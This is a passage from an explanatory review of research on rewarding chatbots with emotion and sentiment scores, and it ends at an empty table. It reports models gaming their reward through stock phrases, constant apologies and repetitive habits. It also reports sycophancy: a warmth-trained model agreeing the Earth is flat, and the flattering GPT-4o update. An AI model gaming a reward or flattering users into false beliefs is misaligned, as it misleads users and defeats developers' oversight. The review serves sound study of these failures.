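No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the accuracy of emotion labels and measured the effect on a chatbot's dialogue. Researchers could test this fairly easily by taking dialogues that people had labelled, adding known amounts of random or systematic error to the labels, training the same chatbot on each version, and asking people which emotions they saw in its replies.

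The closest recent work is on synthetic speech. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) used recordings of ten speakers in five emotional tones. They kept the correct labels for a small part of the recordings and had the speech model label the rest. In one version the model labelled them once, and in another it repeatedly trained on its own labels and relabelled the recordings. They then trained new models on each set of labels and tested these models with a separate emotion classifier and 30 listeners.

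With 5% of the correct labels kept, repeated labelling raised the F1 of the automatic labels from about 0.35 to over 0.45. The emotion in the resulting speech also became clearer. The separate classifier's F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.50, and listeners preferred the version with better labels 63% of the time. With only 1% kept, the labels improved less and listeners had no preference. Too much training between rounds made the labels worse than those the model had started with, because the model was learning from its own mistakes.

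The same experiment compared these models with one trained entirely on correct labels. The separate classifier scored that model at 0.46 and the best self-labelled model at 0.50, but listeners preferred the correctly labelled model 63% of the time. Sanders and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a speech model was trained on completely random word-stress labels. Listeners rated its general quality nearly as high as that of a model trained on automatic labels, although nobody could control which words it stressed.

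Two dialogue studies varied the emotional guidance a model received, but not the accuracy of its training labels. *CAPE* (2024), a Chinese dataset for emotional dialogue, reports that giving a model the correct emotion for its next reply, rather than no label, raised the reply's word-overlap score against a reference speaker's reply from 26.5 to 29.8 out of 100. A model that knows the emotion of the reference reply has an obvious advantage in matching it. Jin and colleagues asked people to compare replies produced with and without their emotional steering. Excluding ties and cases where both replies were bad, people preferred the steered replies 86% of the time. The steering evidently affected the replies, but the comparison doesn't show how much better they would have been with more accurate emoji labels.

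## Whether optimisation exploits the classifier's errors

A chatbot that learns from labelled replies copies the classifier's errors about as often as they occur in its data. Using the classifier's scores as a reward can make those errors much more common, because training raises the probability of any reply that scores well, whether the reply is good or the classifier overrates it.

Random errors in a reward tend to average out, but if the classifier systematically overrates a phrase, the chatbot earns undeserved reward every time it uses that phrase.

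### Choosing the highest of 20 scores

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect in its simplest form. Write the classifier's score for a reply as

score = quality + error

where quality is what people would think of the reply. Suppose that quality and error are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 units. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen reply scores about 2.64 units above average. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that. The reply is 1.32 units better than average, and the classifier overrates it by another 1.32.

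Half of the gain in score is classifier error, but the user still gets a better reply. With a worse classifier, whose errors are spread twice as widely as quality, the score rises by 4.18 units and quality by only 0.84. Sampling more replies never does harm in this model. With the original classifier, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 replies would raise quality by about 2.29 units.

An imperfect score doesn't have to lead to worse replies. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a scorer that overrates every reply by the same amount but still ranks them all correctly. Wahi also cites work that identifies four ways quality can change as optimisation increases: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall before it rises.

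Rare but very large errors are more dangerous, and a normal distribution contains almost none of them. Suppose one in 1,000 of the chatbot's replies contains a phrase that the classifier overrates so badly that the reply always gets the highest score. A chatbot that sends its first reply will use the phrase 0.1% of the time. With best-of-20 this rises to 2%, and with best-of-1,000 to 63%.

### How a stock reply takes over

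Training can go further, because it changes which replies the chatbot tends to write in the first place. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL

where KL measures how far the chatbot has moved from the model it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible chatbot by this measure gives each reply a probability proportional to

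starting probability × exp(reward / β).

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot uses the stock reply "I'm so happy you shared that with me!" 0.1% of the time before training. The classifier scores this reply 1.0 and every other reply 0.7. People would also score the other replies 0.7, but would give the stock reply only 0.4. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the stock reply by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. With β at 0.03, it multiplies them by exp(0.3/0.03), or about 22,000.

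| Penalty strength β | Share of stock replies | Average classifier score | Average score from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 29% | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 64% | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 0.03 | 96% | 0.99 | 0.41 |

The change is abrupt because the stock reply's advantage is fixed while the penalty for using it depends on β. Always giving that reply would raise the reward by 0.3 and incur a penalty of β × ln(1,000), or about 6.9β. The penalty outweighs the gain at β = 0.1, where it is 0.69, but not at β = 0.03, where it is 0.21. A developer who weakens the penalty gradually could see almost nothing wrong and then, a few steps later, have a chatbot that gives only the stock reply.

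The classifier in this example is exactly right about 99.9% of the chatbot's replies from before training. A developer who tested it on a few hundred of those replies would probably find no errors.

The errors may also grow as training goes on. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of text that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, and that superficial features dominate the score on such text. For a classifier trained on Reddit comments, an example could be a reply that expresses gratitude six times in a row, which few Reddit users would write.

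### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then declined.

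For models trained with reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

R(d) = d(a − b ln d), where d = √KL

Here R is the improvement in the gold score, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). It falls back to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the distance at the peak, or 7.4 times the KL. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL of 7.4 and returns to its starting value at a KL of 55.

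Rafailov and colleagues later found the same pattern in methods that, like Kim's VA-DPO, train directly on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), they used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the formula fitted these methods well too. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't cure the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

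A developer can safely optimise further when the proxy has learned more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. Improvement grew roughly as the square root of the KL or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would therefore allow only about 1.5 times as much KL and about 22% more improvement.

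Aouad and colleagues also concluded that optimising a reward is much like using noisy judgements to choose among independent draws from a normal distribution, which is essentially the best-of-20 example. That example seems to be a reasonable guide to the early part of the curve, and the example of the stock reply seems to be a reasonable guide to what can happen later.

None of these three studies used an emotion classifier as the proxy. A classifier might reach its peak sooner, since it is usually trained to label people's messages rather than to compare a chatbot's replies.

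### Weddings, apologies and "Okay"

The best-known case involved a reward for sentiment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, retells it from a 2022 blog post. While Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, his team accidentally over-optimised a GPT model for positive sentiment. The model steered every story the bloggers asked it to continue to a wedding party, but they took all of the openings from a fiction dataset. The transition usually made sense, although at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

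According to Christiano, a weak sentiment model is more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding earns the highest score however the story begins. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the people who labelled the training data consistently ranked wedding stories as very positive. On either account, the sentiment model correctly scored weddings as positive.

A classifier's probability measures how likely a label is to be correct, but training uses it as a measure of how good the text is. Suppose a classifier gives a text about a wedding a 99% chance of being positive, and a text about two brothers quietly reconciling a 93% chance. Both texts are positive, so an accuracy test would count both labels as correct. But the wedding earns a higher reward, so training favours weddings. A chatbot can therefore learn to exploit a classifier that labels every text correctly.

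*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The chatbot kept apologising because apologies scored well, and training collapsed. The paper gives this as an illustration and doesn't report how often it happens. An emotional-support chatbot could fail in the same way. "I'm so sorry, you put weeks into that" is a good reply to someone who has just lost out on a job, so a scorer trained on good replies may well learn to score apologies highly in general. The chatbot could then learn to apologise even when someone shares good news, such as a promotion.

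The most relevant recent experiment comes from the health company Sword Health and is reported in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply, using prompts from 10,000 conversation samples. The reward model that scored the replies had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, so it was a much better scorer than a sentiment classifier. The chatbot's reward score rose throughout training, but its score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

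The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. By the end, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of 20 habits that the researchers had identified during training, and the average reply showed more than four. In a parallel experiment with short stories, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic".

A single reply that opens with "Okay" does no harm, and a psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to mark it down. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that most other replies open the same way, and neither can an emotion classifier that scores one message at a time.

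Other projects have found cruder exploits. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that recognises emotions was rewarded for including the right emotion words in its answer. It learned to list many emotions, because wrong guesses were not penalised. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a story-writing model's repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 when a language model graded its work against a list of criteria. Some stories also contained strings of stray symbols.

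Developers can run into the same problem without any training, by rewriting a chatbot's prompt until the score goes up. Wahi gives an example from a working system in which one prompt revision raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23% to 80%. The new prompt told the model to use vocabulary the judge scored highly, but the model did not become more precise at finding defects, its actual task.

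### The 2020 MIT experiment

In most of these cases the reward came from a model of people's preferences. But in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested rewards from an emotion classifier and had people rate the results. The team, mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was continuing the 2019 project that compared user sentiment with votes. Their chatbot, which is very old by current standards, had 76.6 million parameters and was trained on film dialogue and Reddit.

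By now they had 45,179 exchanges between users and chatbots, after removing profanity, one-character messages and invalid text. They then computed about 30 automatic signals and kept eight that tended to be higher in replies users had voted up. Two of these, bot sentiment and user sentiment, came from DeepMoji, the emoji classifier. Each had 10% of the weight in a mixed reward, as did user laughter and questions from the chatbot. The other four had 15% each: two measures of similarity between the user's message and the reply, and two measures of how little the chatbot repeated itself.

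The researchers trained some chatbots on the mixed reward and others on a single signal. Eighty paid raters talked to the chatbots for at least six turns and rated them on the same five 1-to-7 scales as before. Each chatbot received 40 sets of ratings. The last column below shows how positively users responded during the conversations, in standard deviations from the average.

| Chatbot | Diversity | Empathy | Total out of 35 | Users' responses |
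|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 4.05 | 3.08 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Mixed reward, no KL penalty | 1.15 | 2.18 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Mixed reward, KL penalty (Q-learning) | 2.65 | 2.28 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Mixed reward, KL penalty (Ψ-learning) | 2.30 | 2.40 | 11.30 | 0.25 |
| Bot sentiment only, KL penalty | 1.88 | 3.20 | 12.05 | 0.14 |
| User sentiment only, KL penalty | 2.90 | 3.23 | 14.40 | 0.05 |
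| Less repetition only, KL penalty | 2.95 | 3.65 | 15.48 | 0.05 |

Without a KL penalty, the chatbot was nearly unusable. It scored 8.70, and the lowest possible total is 5. It constantly asked questions in sentences of the maximum length, many of them nonsense, such as "where did you say to me?" Much of this came from the signal for questions, which gave half a point for a word like "where" and another half for a question mark.

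The training method made the problem worse. For each next word, the chatbot estimated the future reward of about 20,000 candidates and favoured the highest estimate. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, because picking the highest favours those that err upward. Trying out replies on users would have revealed these overestimates, but the chatbot learned only from stored conversations.

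The KL penalty helped a great deal by rewarding words to which the original model assigned high probability and discouraging the chatbot from concentrating on a handful of words. The chatbots wrote plausible sentences, and users responded more warmly to them than to the untuned model. They also became more polite, cheerful and supportive. But the raters gave them only 11.30 to 12.18, compared with 16.03 for the model that had received no reward. Users' votes had favoured all eight signals before training, yet optimising for them lowered the chatbot's ratings.

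Jaques and colleagues put this down to repetition. They suspected that, with so little data, the chatbots had settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. The ratings support this. The chatbot trained on user sentiment scored 1.63 points less in total than the untuned model, and lower diversity ratings accounted for 1.15 of those points. Its empathy rating was slightly higher than the untuned model's. The chatbot trained only to avoid repetition came closest to the untuned model, scoring 15.48. However, the chatbots trained on the mixed reward were still repetitive, even though avoiding repetition made up 30% of that reward.

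The experiment doesn't show whether the chatbots exploited DeepMoji's mistakes. One chatbot told a user "i'm so excited to meet new people", and DeepMoji would be right to score that message as cheerful. To detect exploitation, the researchers would have needed a second classifier or human labels for the same messages. They did show that a chatbot can earn more of a reward and draw warmer messages from users, yet still be worse to talk to.

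They repeated the experiment with a stronger starting model, and the earlier table of rewards shows the single-reward results. The untuned model scored 18.59, while the best reward-trained chatbot, which was trained on user sentiment, scored 15.40. The pattern therefore held for two starting models, though both were small and used the same kind of data.

### Rewarding the chatbot's sentiment or the user's

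As a reward, bot sentiment looks easier to exploit than user sentiment, because the chatbot writes the text that the classifier scores. To exploit an error in user sentiment, the chatbot has to get a person to write something the classifier misreads. It might learn which replies provoke a sarcastic "Great, thanks", but replies that irritating would probably also provoke many openly negative messages.

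The ratings fit this argument, with 12.05 for bot sentiment and 14.40 for user sentiment. The chatbot trained on bot sentiment scored especially badly for diversity and for how well its replies related to what the user had said. But the evidence is thin, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (10.14 to 13.96 for bot sentiment and 12.15 to 16.65 for user sentiment) and the repeat experiment didn't include a chatbot trained on bot sentiment alone. There is stronger evidence that rewarding bot sentiment did worse than leaving the model untuned, since the untuned model's interval starts at 14.10.

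Users responded more positively to the chatbot trained on bot sentiment (0.14) than to the one trained on user sentiment (0.05), even though they rated the first only 1.90 out of 7 for quality. This could be chance, or people may return a chatbot's cheerfulness out of politeness, in which case user sentiment partly measures the chatbot's own tone.

User sentiment also becomes easier to exploit when a developer trains a second model to predict it, as Pang and colleagues did, because the chatbot's own reply then determines much of the reward again. If the predictor has learned that exclamation marks tend to precede happy messages, the chatbot can raise its reward by using more of them. And real users can be pleased for bad reasons, such as the chatbot agreeing with everything they say.

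### Defences during training

The KL penalty is the standard defence, and the MIT results show how much difference it can make. However, it penalises good and bad changes alike. If the stock reply in the earlier example had deserved its score of 1.0, the penalty would have discouraged it just as strongly. Distance from the starting model also doesn't reliably indicate harm. Wahi points out that a small change can exploit an error close to the chatbot's original behaviour, and a large one can go in a direction where the scorer is accurate. Huang and colleagues found that their most successful chatbots had moved further from the starting model than those trained in the ordinary way.

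Early stopping is simpler. The developer saves copies of the chatbot during training, tests them with a held-out evaluator, and keeps the best. In the counselling experiment, this would have kept the copy that scored 3.69 on MindEval instead of the final one, which scored 3.37. Jaques and colleagues chose their stopping points by talking to three saved copies of each chatbot, and the copies they chose still got disappointing ratings. Early stopping only prevents damage from further training, so it can't help if the chatbot gets worse from the start.

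Another defence is an ensemble, which combines several classifiers and gives less reward when they disagree. Suppose four classifiers score the stock reply and only one overrates it. The average score is 0.775, and at β = 0.03 the reply reaches about 1% instead of 96%. Taking the lowest of the four scores would remove its advantage. But if all four were trained on GoEmotions, they may all overrate the same reply, in which case the ensemble gives no protection. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 study whose title states that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

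As a related precaution, the MIT team estimated each future reward five times, with different parts of the network switched off, and took the lowest estimate. Without a KL penalty, this raised the total rating only from 8.70 to 9.38, a difference within the margin of error, and the rating fell slightly in the repeat experiment. The precaution dealt with uncertainty about future rewards, so it couldn't have corrected DeepMoji's own errors.

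A developer can also retrain the scorer as the chatbot changes. Huang and colleagues developed R2M, a method that does this with little compute. The scorer, a reward model, receives the chatbot's internal activations along with its text. After each round of training, the reward model is updated by treating the chatbot's highest-scoring reply to a prompt as better than its lowest-scoring one. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, R2M raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's agreement with reference preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

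A simpler version, which updated only the last part of the reward model and did not use the activations, reached 31.0% on the chat test. On a summarising task, it lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. Neither version adds new human judgements, so if the reward model already gives apologies high scores, ranking replies by those scores seems more likely to reinforce that tendency than to correct it. For an emotion classifier, it would be safer to have people label some of the chatbot's highest-scoring replies and retrain on those.

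Retraining the reward model may not stop a chatbot from exploiting it. Baldo and colleagues retrained theirs on the bad habits they had discovered, and the chatbot still learned to exploit it. Training on longer conversations with a simulated user didn't prevent this either.

Comparing replies can be more robust than scoring them one by one. Dharna and colleagues describe a project that searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe replies, using a classifier's probability of "unsafe" as the score. The search filled up with useless prompts that led the classifier to label safe replies unsafe. The researchers switched to a judge that compared replies, which was harder to fool. The Echo-N1 team also switched to comparisons after its chatbot exploited a reward model that gave each reply a single score.

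Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that they added during training. Every five steps, a large language model reviewed 32 of the chatbot's recent replies with their scores and wrote a rule against one habit that the reward model seemed to score highly. A smaller model then checked every new reply against the rules, and each violation reduced the reward by 0.5 points. The chatbot's MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and was still 3.80 at the end, while its reward was slightly lower than without the penalties. The method works only on habits that the language model detects. Replies that began with "Okay" spread just as quickly as before until a rule explicitly covered them.

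## Whether a conversation that reads as more positive is better for the user

If an emotion classifier never made a mistake, a chatbot could not raise its reward by using phrases that the classifier overrates, but the chatbot's developer would still have to decide whether positive emotion is the right thing to reward.

Suppose the person who lost the job shows the chatbot a cover letter for their next application, and the letter names the wrong company. If the chatbot answers "It's perfect, they'd be lucky to have you!", the person may reply, "aww thank you, that made my day". If it points out the mistake, they may reply, "oh god, ok, fixing it". A perfect classifier would label the first reply happy and the second embarrassed, so a reward for user sentiment would favour the flattery.

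People are usually pleased when someone helps them, so a happy message is some evidence of a good reply. How reliable that evidence is depends on how often replies please users without helping them, or the reverse, and on whether training makes such replies more common.

### What selecting for joy did to BlenderBot

The best evidence for emotion signals comes from Pang and colleagues. They had 3.1 million replies that the chatbot BlenderBot sent to members of the public between August 2022 and January 2023, along with the users' messages. They tried several rules for labelling these replies good or bad, including the joy rule described earlier. Another rule was based only on whether the user replied, two on word counts, and two on a sentiment classifier trained on tweets. The sentiment rules had the same five-word minimum as the joy rule because the classifiers performed poorly on very short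 messages.

Each rule had its own selector, a model that picked one of BlenderBot's 20 candidate replies. The selectors were not very accurate. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad replies, the joy selector was right 67.5% of the time.

Crowd workers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's normal ones and chose whichever was more sensible, engaging and friendly. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost. Each of the other columns shows how often GPT-3.5, a language model, found a particular habit in the replies.

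| What the selector looked for | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Most probable reply | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 43.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% | 47.5% |
| User writes 5 or more words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 19.0% | 56.0% |
| User writes 20 or more words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% | 46.0% |
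| Next message not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Next message positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 41.0% |
| Next message joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% | 49.0% |

Selecting for joy made controversial replies rarer and produced replies that workers preferred. Selecting for any response from the user made controversial replies more common, possibly because provoked users write back. These results give developers a good reason to reward joy over engagement if they have to choose between the two.

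Pang and colleagues tested only the leads for statistical significance. The leads for joy and for 20 or more words were significant at the 5% level, and the lead for non-negative messages only at the 10% level. The lead for positive messages was not significant at either level. The tests were also slightly biased towards finding a lead, because the researchers extended the comparisons from 100 to 200 only for selectors that had done well in the first 100. For the habits, if each percentage comes from 200 replies, a rough calculation suggests that the fall in controversial replies under joy (from 34% to 17%) and the rise in information-seeking are unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in insincere replies, from 40% to 45%, could easily be due to chance.

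Replies chosen for joy may owe some of their lead to the selection of a sensible reply out of 20 rather than to emotion. When workers compared them with BlenderBot's most probable replies, the replies chosen for joy won 33% of the time and lost 29%.

The workers also judged single replies as bystanders, and "friendly" is close to what a joy selector is designed to pick. Nobody talked to the new versions of BlenderBot, so the experiment can't show whether users would have felt happier or benefited from the conversations. Fewer controversial replies may not be an improvement either, as Pang and colleagues warned. If a user's landlord has kept their deposit, "That sounds illegal, and you should fight it" is more controversial but also more useful than "Hope your week gets better!"

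### People who prefer the answer that serves them worse

Companies treat positive tone as a sign of benefit, though with some caution. Anthropic found that people who came to its chatbot Claude for support or advice typically expressed more positive feelings as the conversation went on, and took this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. One of its researchers said in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) that the company couldn't claim lasting emotional benefits from these shifts. Improvement within a conversation is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, since a person may calm down after venting to anyone. In the MIT experiments, users responded warmly even to chatbots they rated poorly.

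In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what people were inclined to do after a conversation. They first measured how common sycophancy (excessive agreement, flattery or validation) is in 11 language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When users of a Reddit forum had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models still endorsed that person's actions in 51% of cases.

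In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Those given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those given a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In an experiment with imagined conflicts, where other people had already judged the participant's side to be wrong, the figures were 62% and 28%.

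Across the experiments, people still rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more and were keener to use the chatbot again. A reward based on how much users like a reply would therefore have favoured the chatbot that left them less willing to make up with the other person. Cheng and colleagues measured liking and trust rather than emotion, but the replies people preferred probably wouldn't have drawn unhappier messages. The results cover only intentions just after a conversation, and some participants in the experiment with real conflicts may well have been in the right.

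### Training for warmth and the cost in accuracy

A chatbot may also start agreeing with false beliefs even when nobody rewards it for agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five language models on the rewritten replies, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. They published a revised version of the paper in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

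The researchers gave the original and warmth-trained models questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the largest increase was 8.6 points, on the medical questions.

The gap depended on what else the user said. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief, and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel down and agrees that the Earth is flat.

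Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to check that warmth was to blame:

- They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the damage.
- The warm models gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length still left an increase of 7.0 points.
- Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.
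- Simply instructing a model to be warm, with no training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

The cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth, and the models date from 2024. Still, the controls rule out the most obvious alternative explanations.

The models in this experiment learned by imitating examples, without an emotion classifier or a reward, so the result applies most directly to developers who train on replies chosen for their warmth. It probably also applies to rewarding a bot's sentiment, if that produces a similar style. But warmth differs from positivity. A sentiment classifier may well score "I'm so sorry, that must hurt" as negative, even though it is warm. A reward for positivity alone might therefore damage accuracy less than warmth training does, or in a different way.

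Cheng and colleagues kept the advice the same and changed only how it sounded. They found that a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to people's judgements of their conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to change only how their models sounded, but the answers changed as well. Warm wording may be harmless in itself, but training a model to use it can alter what the model says.

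### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Votes can favour agreeable replies, so the extra reward probably added to the sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

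OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the version because of the users' reactions. It later said this was the wrong decision.

A vote differs from an emotion score because it is a deliberate judgement of a reply, whereas a happy message is a by-product of the conversation. But both record the user's reaction before they can find out whether the advice was any good, so user sentiment is likely to share this bias. Bot sentiment doesn't depend on the user's reaction, and in principle a cheerful correction could score as highly as cheerful agreement. A reward for joy might also have discouraged some of what went wrong in April, since a chatbot that fuels a user's anger will tend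 to get angry messages back. The case is therefore a warning about rewarding approval in general, and only indirect evidence about emotion classifiers.

### How optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on a reward model that has learned from people's preferences.) Take a user who states a false belief, and let p be the share of the model's replies that agreed with it before training. With the usual KL penalty, of strength β, the best possible model by that measure agrees with the following probability:

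p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over replies that agree with the user, and m₀ is the same average over replies that correct the user. Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

For example, suppose that 20% of replies agree at first, and that every agreeing reply gets a reward of 0.8 and every correction 0.7. With β at 0.1, m₁ is 2.7 times m₀ and the share that agree rises to 40%. With β at 0.05, the share rises to 65%. If only 1% had agreed at first, the share would reach about 3% at β = 0.1, so a model that seldom agrees with false beliefs changes little. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections get higher rewards on average.

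Shapira and colleagues then checked how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The models gave agreement the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling became more likely to select an agreeing reply as n grew, while on the rest it became more likely to select a correction. Optimisation can therefore also reduce sycophancy, if the reward model scores corrections higher.

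These were reward models trained on human preferences. The formula holds for any reward, including an emotion classifier's score, but the gap between m₁ and m₀ has to be measured. A developer could measure it before training anything by running the same test on a joy selector like the one built for BlenderBot.

Optimising for user sentiment may make replies worse for the user by making them more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. With user sentiment, the user who wrote the prompt always supplies the score. An independent rater who knows that the Earth is round has no such reason to favour a reply that says it is flat.

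They also derive a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing is β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if corrections already do at least as well. In the example it is 0.1, equal to the advantage that agreeing replies had. The researchers didn't train a model with this penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method needs a program to detect agreement with false beliefs, and a chatbot could also learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

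### A proposed penalty for mirroring the user's mood

Another proposal uses a sentiment model to restrain a chatbot. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, worry about chatbots that reflect a young person's anxiety back and so make it seem justified. They argue that adult raters prefer comforting replies, while teenagers need some friction to learn to manage their feelings. Their reward for a reply y to a message x is

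helpfulness − λ × max(0, similarity − τ)

where similarity compares the outputs of a sentiment model, originally trained on tweets, for the two texts. They suggest λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3. A reply with a similarity of 0.8 to the user's message would lose 0.05, and one with a similarity below 0.3 would lose nothing. The threshold is there so that the chatbot aims for a different mood from the user's without being pushed towards the opposite one.

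Jiao and colleagues offer the settings as a theoretical starting point and didn't train or test a model. They propose an evaluation that would begin with experts rating 500 pairs of replies and end with a trial among adolescents.

The formula seems likely to miss much of what it is meant to catch. If a teenager writes "everyone at school hates me", the reply "That sounds really painful" would lose points because its sentiment is close to that of the message. "Cheer up, tomorrow will be amazing!" would not lose points, though it helps less. A chatbot could also endorse the teenager's belief in a neutral tone without penalty, because sentiment doesn't show whether two texts agree. Even a neutral answer to a neutral question could count as mirroring. The counselling system DELTA, described earlier, rewards replies that are emotionally close to the client, so researchers don't agree on which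 direction is better.

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that an emotionally neutral chatbot could respond coldly to someone in acute distress, that users might leave for a more flattering competitor, and that their ideal of objectivity is rooted in Western traditions. They would have the chatbot switch to the stricter behaviour only when another classifier detects strong emotion, with separate safeguards for crises. They also consider validation harmless for adults, but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, whose participants had a mean age of 38, are evidence against that.

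### Emotion as one reward among several

Supporters of emotion signals could reply that developers can combine a reward for joy with rewards for accuracy and safety, so that flattery lowers the total reward.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested a version of this at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, which the company calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). They compared a 70-billion-parameter model trained without the Love reward with versions that gave it a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, giving each version at least a million prompts from real users.

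| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
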